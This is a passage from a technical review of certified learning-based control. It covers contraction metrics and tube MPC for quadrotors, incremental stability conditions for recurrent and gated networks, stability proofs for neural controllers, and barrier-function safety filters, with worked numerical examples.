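The first task is to find a metric and a feedback together. For some plants, the metric can come from physics. The inertia matrix, for example, is an easy choice for mechanical systems such as robot arms. For other plants, there are three main numerical methods.

- **Linear matrix inequalities.** After a change of variables, the contraction condition becomes linear in the unknown matrices, and a semidefinite program can solve it.
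- **Sum-of-squares programming.** If the dynamics are polynomial or rational, the program looks for a metric that turns the condition into a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Tsukamoto and colleagues warn that the problem grows exponentially with the number of variables and basis functions.
- **Learned metrics.** A neural network can learn to output M(x), either from metrics computed offline or jointly with the feedback. Joint training gives up convexity, so it may stop at a poor solution.

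The first route can be applied to the quadrotor benchmark, on which the Lipschitz tube fits for only two steps. The only nonlinear terms in the quadrotor's equations are the tangents of the pitch and roll angles. The slope of tan φ is 1 + tan²φ, which lies between 1 and 2 as long as the angle stays within 45 degrees. The matrix of partial derivatives therefore depends on two unknown numbers, the squared tangents of the two angles, each between 0 and 1. The inequality is linear in that matrix, so it holds for every combination of the two numbers if it holds for the four extreme ones. Köhler and colleagues solve it for one constant metric and one linear feedback.

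The corner check also completes the second task, verifying ρ on the whole region. It is hard to extend to a neural network, because 50 neurons can each have their own range of slopes, which gives 2⁵⁰ corners. Other designs test the condition at sampled states, which is the natural check for a learned metric. The proof then needs a margin at every sample and a bound on how fast the condition can change, as with a cover for the model error. On the benchmark, the continuous-time rate is 0.192 per second, which gives ρ = 0.944 for a step of 0.3 seconds.

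Next, w̄ has to go into the new distance, and here a careless conversion can ruin the certificate. The metric on the benchmark has the constants c₁ = 0.016 and c₂ = 23.63. Multiplying the largest disturbance, 0.5, by √c₂ gives 2.43, which is valid but assumes that the disturbance acts in the most heavily weighted direction. Köhler and colleagues instead compute the largest size that the actual disturbances can have in the metric, which is 0.165, about a fifteenth as large. Over one step this adds 0.048. (The paper prints 0.48, but its own formula gives 0.048.)

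The tube is then 0.37 after ten steps and would never exceed 0.86. With the careless conversion, it would be 5.5 after ten steps. The metric is scaled so that every state within distance 1 of the target meets all the constraints, so a tube of 5.5 would leave no room.

Constraint tightening uses the same scaling. For a constraint h_j(z, v) ≤ 0, the controller enforces h_j(z_k, v_k) + c_j s_k ≤ 0, where c_j is the most that h_j can change per unit of distance, including the change caused by the feedback's correction of the input. On the benchmark, the tightening uses at most 37 per cent of the margin between the target and each constraint, so the plan never has to stay more than 0.37 metres from the wall.

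Finally, each plan must end in a *terminal set*. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025) explain its role in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. When the controller reuses the rest of its old plan, a simple feedback law can supply the missing last step. If that law keeps the state in the terminal set and meets the tightened constraints there, a valid plan exists at every later time. The controller never has to apply the law, because it computes a better plan at each step.

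On the benchmark, the terminal set contains all states within 1 − 0.37 = 0.63 of the target. A new measurement can differ from the old prediction by up to 0.048, and contraction shrinks this difference to 0.027 by the end of the horizon. The feedback reduces the maximum distance from the target from 0.63 to 0.595. The new plan therefore ends within 0.595 + 0.027 = 0.622 of the target, which is still inside the set.

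### What the tube costs online

During operation, the controller needs only numbers such as ρ, w̄ and c_j, not V or κ. If w̄ is constant, it can compute all the tightened constraints in advance. The main competing method on the benchmark, published by Villanueva and colleagues in 2017, optimises both the tube's shape and the feedback at every step.

| Method | Extra variables per step | Computing time, compared with ordinary MPC | Ten-step plan at the full disturbance |
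|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz tube | none | same | impossible |
| Contraction tube, constant w̄ | none | same | possible |
| Tube optimised online | 55 states and 30 inputs | about 500 times | possible |

The factor of 500 comes from an earlier test of the online method, where the time per iteration rose from 159 microseconds to 81.6 milliseconds. Köhler and colleagues acknowledge that the online method can be less conservative in general because it adapts the metric to each plan, although both methods handle the same disturbance here.

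The contraction tube's advantage over three seconds comes mostly from replacing a poor norm. Even without feedback, an exact tube would need only 0.3 metres near the wall, slightly less than 0.37, and would leave the angle limits untouched. Feedback pays off over longer horizons. Without it, the drift towards the wall grows by 0.1 metres per second and uses up the whole metre after ten seconds, whereas the contraction tube stays below 0.86 for good. (The test enforces the constraints only every 0.3 seconds, so a full certificate would also have to cover the time in between.)

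### When the error bound varies with the state

A constant w̄ wastes the accuracy that a learned model has near its data. The tube can use a bound that varies with the plan, but the controller evaluates that bound at the planned state, while the plant may be a distance s away, where the error could be larger. If the error bound changes by at most L_w per unit of distance, the recursion becomes

s_{k+1} = (ρ + L_w)s_k + w̄(z_k, v_k)

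Contraction must now outpace this additional growth as well, so the tube stays finite only if ρ + L_w is below 1.

Köhler and colleagues use such a bound in the version of their benchmark where two coefficients vary by 10 per cent, which makes the model error depend on the angles and commands. They impose a contraction rate of at least 0.4 per second and a growth of at most 0.3, which leaves a net rate of only 0.1. The controller finds a safe 15-step plan by flying more gently, with peak angles and commands 30 to 70 per cent lower than before. A constant bound would have required cutting either the permitted angles and commands or the uncertainty by 85 per cent. With the varying bound, computation takes about 4.5 times as long as for ordinary MPC, and a simpler, looser formula cuts that time by about a third.

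Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, apply the same idea to a learned model. A Gaussian process predicts a value together with a standard deviation, which is small near the data and larger elsewhere. Their error bound is a multiple of that standard deviation and holds everywhere with a chosen probability. In continuous time the size δ of the tube follows

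δ̇ = −(α − L_G)δ + G_M w(z) + E_M

where w(z) is the error bound at the planned state, G_M converts it to the metric, E_M covers other disturbances, and L_G limits how fast the unknown part of the dynamics can change. The tube is certain to level off only if α exceeds L_G. The metric also has to satisfy the contraction condition for every slope that the unknown part might have, which lets the designer compute it before the model has seen any new data.

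Dubied and colleagues tested the contraction method on a simulated quadrotor with six states that flies over a hill in a vertical plane. Near the ground, its rotors produce an additional force, which the model must learn, starting from 52 measurements. Computing the metric and the constants took 5.5 minutes. The plan covers 50 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They compared the method with a 2018 method by Koller and colleagues, which linearises the dynamics at each step and adds a bound on the linearisation error. The tube from Koller's method grew exponentially and diverged numerically after about one second, while the contraction tube remained bounded.

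Updating the model during the flight can invalidate a plan that was valid before the update. New data shift the prediction as well as narrowing the error bound, so the new bound may not lie inside the old one. Dubied and colleagues keep several successive models and use the intersection of their bounds, which can only shrink. They also let the optimiser mix the models' predictions, so the old prediction remains available. In the test, learning in flight brought the quadrotor to the terminal set 6 per cent sooner and lowered the tracking cost by 9 per cent.

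These gains are modest, and the computation is still slow. On a laptop, each optimiser iteration took 51 milliseconds without learning and 89 with it, while the controller acts every 150 milliseconds and may need many iterations. The simulation also took the slope limits from the true ground force and assumed the multiple of the standard deviation to be 3 instead of deriving it, but an engineer with a real quadrotor would not know either value.

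### Where the method fails

If the solver finds no metric, the design stops, as Dubied and colleagues say of their own method. The plant may still be able to contract, because the solver searched only among metrics and feedbacks of one chosen form. A metric that varies with the state may work where a constant one does not. A smaller region can also help. Limiting the benchmark quadrotor to 30 degrees instead of 45 reduces the maximum of tan²φ from 1 to 1/3, but makes manoeuvres slower.

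Other plants admit no suitable metric whatever its form. Polver, Limon and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems*, study an example with three states and two inputs:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + u₁

x₂⁺ = x₂ + u₂

x₃⁺ = x₃ + x₁u₂

(A disturbance, left out here, changes the effect of u₁ by up to 2.5 per cent.) Suppose the plan rests at the origin and the plant is off by a small amount ε in the third state. The inequalities for V and κ bound x₁ and u₂ by a fixed multiple of ε. Their product, the only term that can correct the third state, is therefore at most of order ε². So for small ε, the error cannot shrink by a fixed factor at each step for any V and κ. A controller can still steer this system to the origin by moving x₁ away and back, much as a driver parks a car that cannot slide sideways.

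Polver and colleagues control this system with a method their title calls contraction-based, but they use the word for a different property. They require some function of the predicted state to fall by a given factor at some point within the horizon. This brings the state to its target without making neighbouring trajectories converge. Their tube uses no feedback and relies on Lipschitz constants, with a separate one for each pair of states. It is therefore worth checking whether "contraction" in a certificate refers to the distance between two trajectories.

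The separate constants keep the tube from growing geometrically, but it still grows. After ten steps it reaches 2.0 in the first state, against a limit of 4, and 4.5 in the third, against a limit of 10. Polver and colleagues state that a horizon of more than ten steps would leave no permitted state, but if one continues their recursion, the tube first exceeds a limit at step 15. They used a grid of 8,000 starting states to estimate the factor by which their function falls, which supports that factor but does not prove it. With their chosen horizon of ten steps, they saw no violation in 100 simulated runs.

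Their second example, four connected water tanks, has a contraction rate close to 1. The constants imply that an error in a tank's level shrinks by only 4 or 5 per cent in each 15-second step, and the upper tanks pass their errors on to the lower ones. After the 17 steps of the horizon, the tube for the first tank extends 0.235 metres above and below the predicted level, which fits within the permitted range. It would level off at about 0.97 metres in each direction if the horizon were extended indefinitely. The permitted levels span only 1.16 metres, so this bound is finite but useless for a long horizon. Feedback that corrects the levels could lower the bound.

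Faster sampling moves ρ towards 1 but also reduces w̄, so a rate close to 1 is not alarming in itself. Sampling the benchmark quadrotor ten times as fast would raise ρ from 0.944 to 0.994 and lower w̄ from 0.048 to 0.0049, leaving w̄/(1 − ρ) at 0.86. This ratio, computed in the metric, is the number to compare with the margin that the constraints leave.

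## Proving stability with the neural network in the loop

A contraction tube requires a proof that distances between trajectories shrink everywhere in the region, but a neural network has too many extreme combinations of activation slopes to check one by one. Because the slope of each activation function lies in a known range, a condition on the network's weights can replace these checks. Such a condition can prove that the model's trajectories converge when the network models the plant, or that the closed loop is stable when the network is the controller or corrects one.

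### Two stability properties of a recurrent model

Sensors often measure only part of a plant's state. A *recurrent network* can still model such a plant, because it has an internal state x that carries information about past inputs u from one step to the next. The network is *input-to-state stable* (ISS) if, from any initial state and for any permitted input,

‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γ(max ‖u‖)

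Here β falls to zero as the step number k grows, and γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The incremental form, δISS, bounds the gap between two trajectories a and b in the same way:

‖x_a(k) − x_b(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x_a(0) − x_b(0)‖, k) + γ(max ‖u_a − u_b‖)

If both trajectories receive the same input, the last term vanishes and they converge. If the inputs differ slightly, the remaining gap is small.

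A network can have a bounded state without being δISS. The state of x⁺ = tanh(2x) never leaves the interval from −1 to 1, but it settles near 0.96 from any positive start and near −0.96 from any negative one. Two trajectories that start on opposite sides of zero therefore never converge to each other, however close together they start.

### A condition on the weights

Consider the network x⁺ = tanh(Wx + Uu), and let Δx and Δu be the differences between the states and inputs of two trajectories. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, and tanh acts on each entry separately. Each entry of Δx⁺ is therefore no larger than the same entry of WΔx + UΔu. Now measure a vector v by

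‖v‖_P = √(p₁v₁² + … + p_n v_n²)

with a positive weight p_i for each neuron. Shrinking an entry never increases this norm, so

‖Δx⁺‖_P ≤ ρ‖Δx‖_P + ‖UΔu‖_P

where ρ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector in this norm. If ρ is below 1, the gap after k steps is at most ρ^k times the initial gap plus the largest ‖UΔu‖_P divided by 1 − ρ, which proves δISS.

D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, prove a more general version that allows other activations and lets some states be linear. Solving a small semidefinite program gives the weights. The norm must not contain cross terms between neurons, because an activation that shrinks one entry of a vector could then make the vector longer. For example, if the squared length is v₁² + v₂² − 1.8v₁v₂, shrinking the second entry of (1, 1) to 0 increases the squared length from 0.2 to 1.

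The choice of weights in the norm can decide whether the proof succeeds. D'Amico and colleagues give the example of a two-neuron echo state network, a recurrent network whose internal weights are random and fixed. It fails an older condition, which requires the ordinary norm of its state matrix to be below 1, because that norm is 1.14. With weights of 2.14 and 0.72 on the neurons and 1.03 on a stored input, the stretching factor falls to about 0.91.

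Conditions in ordinary norms can also become stricter as a model's memory grows. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) lists one for networks that predict the next output from the last N inputs and outputs. If the activations have slopes of at most 1, the condition requires the product of the two layers' norms to be below 1/√N, which is 0.71 for N = 2 and 0.2 for N = 25. D'Amico and colleagues certify a network with N = 2 and a product of 0.88, and prove that their condition holds for every one-layer network of this type that satisfies the older one.

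### Gated recurrent networks

Many practical models use a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), which adjusts how long it retains information. Its new state is an average of the old state and a candidate r,

x⁺ = zx + (1 − z)r

computed separately for each entry. The update gate z lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state and the input. The candidate is a tanh of the input and of the state multiplied by a second gate f.

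Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derive a δISS condition for GRU networks. Suppose two trajectories receive the same input, all entries of their states lie between −1 and 1, and the largest entry of the gap between their states is Δ in absolute value. Let R, F and Z be the matrices through which the state affects the candidate, the gate f and the update gate, respectively. The gap can then grow in three ways.

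- The candidates differ by at most cΔ, with c = ‖R‖(f̄ + ¼‖F‖). Here f̄ is the largest value of the gate f, and ¼ is the steepest slope of the function that computes the gates.
- Averaging the old state with the candidate therefore contributes at most zΔ + (1 − z)cΔ.
- The two trajectories also have different update gates. This shifts the average between two values at most 1 + r̄ apart, where r̄ bounds the candidate, and adds at most ¼(1 + r̄)‖Z‖Δ.

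The sum is smaller than Δ for every possible z if

c + ¼(1 + r̄)‖Z‖/(1 − z̄) < 1

where z̄ is the largest value of the update gate. All norms here use the largest entry. The condition is easy to evaluate, but it combines worst cases that may never occur together. The factor 1/(1 − z̄) equals 1 + eˢ, where s is the largest row sum of the absolute weights and biases of the update gate. It is 8.4 for s = 2 and about 3,000 for s = 8, so ordinary training can easily produce a network that fails.

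Bonassi and colleagues impose the condition by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever the left-hand side exceeds 0.95. The penalty alone does not guarantee that the condition holds, so they also let training stop only when every layer satisfies it, which is enough for a network with several layers.

They tested this on a simulated plant with two pumps and four connected water tanks, where sensors measured the level in only two of the tanks. The training data consisted of 20 runs of 1,500 samples each, taken every 15 seconds, which is 125 hours of operation in total. The model had three layers with seven states each. A fit of 100 per cent means a perfect prediction, and a model that always predicts the average level scores zero.

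| | Trained with the δISS condition | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit on five test runs | 97.05% | 97.21% |
| Mean squared test error | 0.00044 | 0.00039 |
| Passes through the training data | 640 | 383 |
| Left-hand side of the condition minus 1 | below −0.05 | above 3,000 |

The condition barely reduced accuracy but made training take two thirds longer. The unconstrained network also predicted the test runs well from random initial states, so the effect of its initial state evidently faded too. Its score of over 3,000 therefore probably reflects how conservative the condition is, not instability.

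*Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) notes that stability tests based on quadratic constraints are less conservative but only cover networks without gates. The paper analyses control loops in which a gated network acts as a virtual sensor, estimating a quantity from other measurements.

### Networks that are stable by construction

Training with a stability constraint is awkward even for linear models, because the average of two stable matrices can be unstable. The matrix [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and its transpose are both stable, but their average, [[0.5, 1], [1, 0.5]], stretches the vector (1, 1) by 50 per cent at every step. A training algorithm that moves in a straight line between two stable models may pass through unstable ones.

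Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, remove the constraint by changing which parameters the algorithm trains. For a scalar model x⁺ = ax, one could set a = tanh(θ) and train θ. Every θ then gives a stable model, so training needs no stability penalty or final check. Revay and colleagues construct a similar map for a whole network, from any list of real numbers to weights that satisfy a contraction condition. They compare it to a semidefinite programming technique that writes a matrix as VVᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues for any real V.

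A *recurrent equilibrium network* combines a linear system with a layer of neurons:

x⁺ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u + b_x

w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + b_v)

where w holds the outputs of the neurons and σ is the activation function. The network's name comes from the second equation, in which w appears on both sides, so the computer has to solve for it at each step. A simpler variant lets each neuron depend only on earlier ones, which makes w a direct calculation. Revay and colleagues report that this variant often performs about as well.

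Although restricted to contracting models, the class includes all stable linear systems, all deep feedforward networks and all the sets of contracting recurrent networks known at the time. The designer can also prescribe a Lipschitz bound from the network's inputs to its outputs. The models can be trained with ordinary gradient methods, without solving matrix inequalities at every step, a requirement that had limited earlier methods to relatively small networks.

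### What MPC does with the property

A controller that plans with a recurrent model needs the model's current state, but no sensor can measure the 21 internal states of the water-tank network. If the model is δISS, the controller can start a copy of the network from any state and feed it the same inputs as the plant, and the copy's state will converge to the model's. At a contraction rate of 0.9, the gap between the two states shrinks by 99 per cent within 44 steps.

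δISS also supplies the ingredients of a contraction tube. The squared norm ‖x − z‖_P² serves as the incremental Lyapunov function, and no corrective feedback is necessary. Obtaining the one-step error bound w̄ needs more care than before. The plant has no counterpart to the network's internal state, so measurements reveal only the error in the predicted outputs. A certificate has to state how it converts that error into a bound on the internal state.

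Schoellig and colleagues cite work that uses δISS to design MPC with proofs of stability and *recursive feasibility*, meaning that a valid plan now guarantees a valid plan at the next step. *Nonlinear MPC for Offset-Free Tracking of systems learned by GRU Neural Networks* (2021) extends the approach to remove the steady error that an imperfect model would otherwise leave. *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) uses a δISS network as the internal model of a different kind of controller and, as its title indicates, is for plants that are already stable.

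### A stable model of an unstable plant

δISS is a property of the model, and imposing it does not make the plant stable. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 1.05x + u, and engineers record data while an existing controller applies u = −0.2x. Every recorded transition then satisfies x⁺ = 0.85x. The model x⁺ = 0.95x + 0.5u also gives 0.85x under this controller, so it fits all the data with zero error and passes the δISS test. Without an input, however, the plant's state grows by 5 per cent at each step, while the model predicts that it shrinks by 5 per cent. An MPC controller using this model would see no need to act.

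The problem would show up in a covering argument, because all the samples lie on a single line in the plane of states and inputs, leaving most of the region far from any measurement. Adding independent variations to the input would help, but more runs under the same controller would not.

Bonassi and colleagues' finding that the condition does little harm applies to plants that have the same property. They checked their simulated tanks using 2,000 random initial conditions and input sequences, which supports δISS but does not prove it. (Testing the property on a real plant belongs with the other checks on the real system.)

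For an unstable plant, the stability requirement should apply to the closed loop. If the model is x⁺ = f(Ax + Bu) and the controller applies u = Kx plus a planned input, the state matrix becomes A + BK. D'Amico and colleagues show how to find the gain K and the weights of the norm together by solving a linear matrix inequality. The model can then represent the plant's instability correctly.

### When two stable parts form an unstable loop

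D'Amico and colleagues prove that a chain of networks satisfies their condition if each network does, but this does not hold for feedback loops. For example, the systems x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + v₁ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + v₂ are both stable, but if each receives the other's state as its input, the sum of the states grows by 50 per cent at every step. A stability proof for a neural controller must therefore cover the whole loop, even if the network and the plant are each stable on their own.

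The *small-gain test* is the simplest way to prove stability with the network in the loop. The gain of a component is the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input, measured over entire signals. If the product of the gains around a loop is below 1, any disturbance shrinks each time it goes around, so the loop is stable. A feedforward network's gain is at most its Lipschitz constant when gain is measured on the differences between two trajectories.

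Consider the loop

x⁺ = 0.9x − φ(x)

where φ is a neural controller whose slope lies between 0 and 1. The linear part, x⁺ = 0.9x + v, has a gain of 10, because a constant input v eventually produces a state of 10v. The network's gain is at most 1. The product is 10, so the small-gain test proves nothing.

But the loop is stable. Each step multiplies the difference between two trajectories by 0.9 − s, where s is the average slope of φ between the two states. Since s lies between 0 and 1, this factor lies between −0.1 and 0.9, so the loop contracts at the rate ρ = 0.9.

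| What the proof uses about φ | Possible factors per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant 1 | −0.1 to 1.9 | no proof |
| Lipschitz constant 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 | borderline |
| Slope between 0 and 1 | −0.1 to 0.9 | contraction at 0.9 |

A Lipschitz constant of 1 also permits φ(x) = −x, which turns the loop into the unstable system x⁺ = 1.9x, so no proof of stability can rely on this constant alone. The constant limits how strongly the controller responds, but not whether it pushes the state towards its target or away from it.

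### Quadratic constraints and dissipativity

With many neurons, one cannot check the slopes one at a time. A quadratic constraint, which LipSDP uses to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, also works for the whole loop. Let Δx be the gap between two states and q the resulting difference in φ. The slope bounds imply q(Δx − q) ≥ 0. The squared gap after one step is

(0.9Δx − q)² = 0.81Δx² − 1.8q(Δx − q) − 0.8q²

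The last two terms are never positive, so the gap shrinks to at most 0.9 times its previous size. For a larger network, solving a semidefinite program gives one multiplier per neuron in place of 1.8, as in LipSDP.

If 0.9x comes from a learned model, this rate keeps the gap between plant and plan below 10w̄.

*Dissipativity* generalises this reasoning to components with internal states. A component is dissipative if a stored quantity V, such as energy, never rises by more than a *supply rate*, a chosen function of the component's input and output. In the example, V is Δx² and the supply rate of the linear part is −1.8q(Δx − q). The slope bounds on φ ensure that this rate is never positive. Small gain corresponds to the supply rate γ²‖v‖² − ‖y‖² for a component with input v, output y and gain γ. *Passivity* uses the product of input and output as the supply rate. An engineer can analyse each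 component separately and then check whether the combined supply rates guarantee that the loop is stable. Recurrent equilibrium networks suit this approach because the designer can prescribe their supply rate before training.

Passivity is easy to build into a learned model of a mechanical or electrical system. Drgoňa and colleagues describe port-Hamiltonian networks, which learn an energy function H and the dynamics

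ẋ = (J − R)∇H + Gu

where ∇H is the gradient of H. The matrix J redistributes energy and R dissipates it. Computing them as J = S − Sᵀ and R = LLᵀ, where S and L are outputs of neural networks, ensures that the stored energy rises only if the input supplies it. But as Drgoňa and colleagues point out, this does not by itself stabilise the right equilibrium. If the plant rests at zero and the learned energy has its minimum at 0.1, the model is still passive but settles in the wrong place.

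### How far from the target the proof holds

Many neural controllers stabilise a plant only near its target, because their outputs saturate. The *region of attraction* is the set of initial states from which the loop converges to the target. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) shows how to compute an ellipsoid inside this region for a linear plant with a neural controller.

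The method replaces slope bounds with *sector bounds*, which limit the ratio of an activation's output to its input, both measured from their values at the target. For tanh around zero, the ratio lies between 0 and 1 for all inputs. If the input stays between −v̄ and v̄, the ratio is at least tanh(v̄)/v̄.

1. Choose an interval for the inputs of the first layer's neurons.
2. Propagate it through the network to get an interval, and hence a sector, for every neuron.
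3. Solve a semidefinite program for a quadratic Lyapunov function V that falls for every activation within its sector.
4. Require, in the same program, that the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 keeps the first layer's inputs inside the chosen interval.

The last step is essential because the sector bounds hold only inside the interval. Since V decreases along trajectories, any trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays there, and the sector bounds remain valid.

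A scalar example shows how the interval affects the result. The controller u = −tanh(x) is applied to the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, so each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − tanh(x)/x.

| Interval | Smallest ratio | Worst factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The proof works for any interval slightly smaller than −5 to 5. The true region of attraction is also about −5 to 5, because outside it the controller is too weak to keep the state from diverging. The global sector from 0 to 1 can't be used to prove stability, since it includes a controller that does not respond at all. For a network with several neurons, the certified region is usually smaller than the true one, because the method treats the neurons' intervals as independent and restricts the region to an ellipsoid.

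Contraction is harder to prove in this example. Neighbouring trajectories approach each other in the ordinary distance only where the slope of tanh exceeds 0.2, which means states between about −1.44 and 1.44. A controller that only has to bring the plant to a fixed target can use the larger region, but a tube around a moving plan needs contraction.

Yin and colleagues' second theorem allows for errors in the plant model. It describes unmodelled dynamics, delays and nonlinearities by *integral quadratic constraints*, which bound a sum over time instead of holding at every instant. These constraints also add information about the activations' slopes to the sector bounds. Yin and colleagues apply the method to an inverted pendulum and to a car's steering with an uncertain actuator.

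### Larger networks and more general proofs

The matrix inequality of Yin and colleagues has a row for every state and every neuron, so a controller with 25 layers of 60 neurons would have more than 1,500 rows, enough to make the program slow. The 2026 analysis by Wang, Seiler and colleagues avoids this growth with depth. But it relies partly on Lipschitz estimates, which discard the sign of a response, so it is probably somewhat less tight than a full analysis when one is practical.

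Other work extends the analysis to more kinds of loops. *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) represents a network by polynomial constraints and uses sum-of-squares programming to find a Lyapunov function. The plant can then be nonlinear, and the certified region need not be an ellipsoid. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses incremental quadratic constraints to design a controller rather than check a finished one, and states that these constraints introduce conservatism.

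### When limiting the Lipschitz constant is enough

The small-gain test failed on x⁺ = 0.9x − φ(x) because the linear part was already close to instability. If a linear feedback of −0.6x is applied first, the linear part becomes 0.3x, and any correction with a Lipschitz constant below 0.7 is safe, compared with a limit of 0.1 without the feedback. A network that only corrects a good conventional controller can therefore have a much larger Lipschitz constant than one that must stabilise the plant alone.

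Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, turn this idea into a design method that searches for a linear feedback, a Lipschitz limit for the network's correction and a set of safe initial states. The feedback and any correction within the limit must together bring the plant from that set to its target without leaving a given safe region, even if the plant's parameters vary within known bounds. The search maximises a weighted sum of the set's volume and the limit, so the designer can balance a larger set against more freedom in training. Training then only has to keep the network's Lipschitz constant below the limit, whereas an earlier method they discuss solves a semidefinite program at every update.

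A similar test applies to networks that imitate MPC. In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, Fabiani and Goulart (2021) consider linear plants and bound the difference between the network's input and the MPC input. If the largest difference is small enough, the plant gets close to the target. If the difference also has a small enough Lipschitz constant near the target, the plant converges to it. For example, if x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x) and the error e is at most 0.1 in magnitude, the state ends up within 0.2 of zero. If e is also zero at zero and has a Lipschitz constant below 0.5 within that range, the state converges to zero.

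Fabiani and Goulart compute both numbers exactly by mixed-integer optimisation. This avoids the weakest step in the reactor certificate of Alsmeier and colleagues, who had to estimate the constant of their MPC law from samples. The exact computation works only for a linear plant with a suitable MPC design and a ReLU network. The test is still conservative, and Fabiani and Goulart report networks in their own example that fail it but behave well.

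Neural Lander, a drone controller that Guanya Shi and colleagues published in 2019, was tested in real flight with a Lipschitz-limited neural network. Near the ground, the airflow from a drone's rotors produces an extra force that is hard to model. The network predicts this force, and the controller subtracts the prediction from the force it would otherwise command. Spectral normalisation limits the network's Lipschitz constant.

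The predicted force depends on the rotor command, which depends on the prediction. In simplified form, the command must satisfy u = a − h(u), where a is the desired force and h is the network's prediction. If h has a Lipschitz constant below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side converges to it. The controller performs one substitution per time step, using the previous command. This leaves a mismatch of at most the Lipschitz constant times the change in the command, and the stability proof requires the drone's ordinary feedback to outweigh it.

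In the flight tests, the drone landed more accurately with the network than with a comparable controller that lacked it. The small-gain argument suited this task because the ordinary feedback already stabilised the drone and the network supplied only a correction. The proof shows that the tracking error shrinks to a level proportional to the largest error in the predicted force. It assumes that the force error is bounded, and the Lipschitz limit on the network does not guarantee this.

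## Proving safety with invariant sets, barrier functions and safety filters

A certificate that the plant will always stay within its constraints requires an invariant set. The invariance condition covers only a single step, so the proof does not require a long prediction.

### One step instead of a horizon

Suppose the learned model is 1.2x + u, its one-step error is at most 0.05, the constraint is |x| ≤ 1 and the actuator is limited to |u| ≤ 0.25. For a plan without feedback, the error bound after ten steps is 1.3. This exceeds the limit of 1, so the tightened constraints would permit no state. Proving that the set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant requires only a one-step check that, from every state in the set, some allowed input keeps the next state inside despite the model error. The hardest states are the edges. At x = 1, the input −0.25 leads to a state of at most 1.2 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 1, and the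 other edge is symmetric. The set is therefore invariant, and the plant can stay in it forever.

Because the controller measures the state before each step, the bound does not grow with the number of steps. The measured state already includes the effects of earlier model errors, and the proof covers every state in the set, however the plant reached it. The Lipschitz constant of 1.2 therefore appears in the bound only once and is not raised to the power of the horizon.

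The error bound w̄ still limits the size of the set. For a model Lx + u with L above 1 and inputs up to ū, the set |x| ≤ c is invariant only if Lc − ū + w̄ ≤ c, so c can be at most (ū − w̄)/(L − 1). Here the largest c is exactly 1. It would fall to 0.5 if the error bound rose to 0.15, and no such set would exist if the bound exceeded 0.25.

### The barrier condition

For most systems, nobody can check the edge of the set by hand. A *barrier function* b describes the set by a formula, as all states with b(x) ≥ 0, and turns invariance into an inequality. Schoellig and colleagues give the discrete-time condition. In its simplest form, with a constant γ between 0 and 1, it is

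b(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x)

If b(x) is not negative, neither is b(x⁺), so a state in the set stays in it. The constant γ limits how quickly the state may approach the edge. With γ = 0.1, b may fall by at most a tenth of its current value in one step. With γ = 1, the state may reach the edge in one step, and the controller only has to act when the next step would otherwise leave the set.

The condition refers to the plant's next state, which the controller cannot compute. It can compute the prediction g(x, u), which is wrong by at most w̄. If b has the Lipschitz constant L_b, that error changes b by at most L_b w̄. The robust condition is therefore

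b(g(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x) + L_b w̄

The last term is a margin added because the model is learned. At the boundary, where b(x) = 0, the controller needs an input that raises b by at least L_b w̄ under the model.

Some barrier functions leave no room for that. In the earlier example, a car approaches a wall at speed v and distance p, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². The natural barrier function is b = p − v²/16, the distance left over after an emergency stop. Full braking keeps b constant, so at the edge of the safe set, where b = 0, no input can increase b and the robust condition has no solution for any w̄ above zero.

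A barrier designed for weaker brakes solves the problem. Let b = p − v²/14, which assumes that the brakes slow the car at only 7 metres per second squared. At 100 miles per hour, the model predicts that full braking for 0.1 seconds raises b by 0.63 metres. If the real brakes deliver only 7, the car ends the step 0.1 metres per second faster than predicted, which roughly cancels that increase. The certificate therefore still holds, but the car must start braking 143 metres from the wall instead of 125.

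The example also shows that using a single Lipschitz constant for all speeds can make a valid design fail verification. The slope of b with respect to speed is v/7, or about 6.4 at 100 miles per hour. Using 6.4 at every speed would require a margin of 0.64 metres even at 10 metres per second, where full braking raises b by only 0.14 metres. The actual loss at that speed is 0.13 metres, so the design is valid, but proving this requires a local Lipschitz constant.

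### Three kinds of safety filter

A *safety filter* passes a proposed input if it can certify the input as safe and otherwise changes it. With a barrier function, the filter looks for the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition. A safety filter works with any controller, including a neural network that nobody has analysed, because the proof concerns only the filter.

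Schoellig and colleagues compare this design with two others. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* starts from the states that violate the constraints and works backwards in time to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest safe set. A *predictive safety filter* looks at each step for a backup plan that begins with an input close to the proposed one, meets the constraints and ends in a small invariant set, so it doesn't need to compute a large set in advance.

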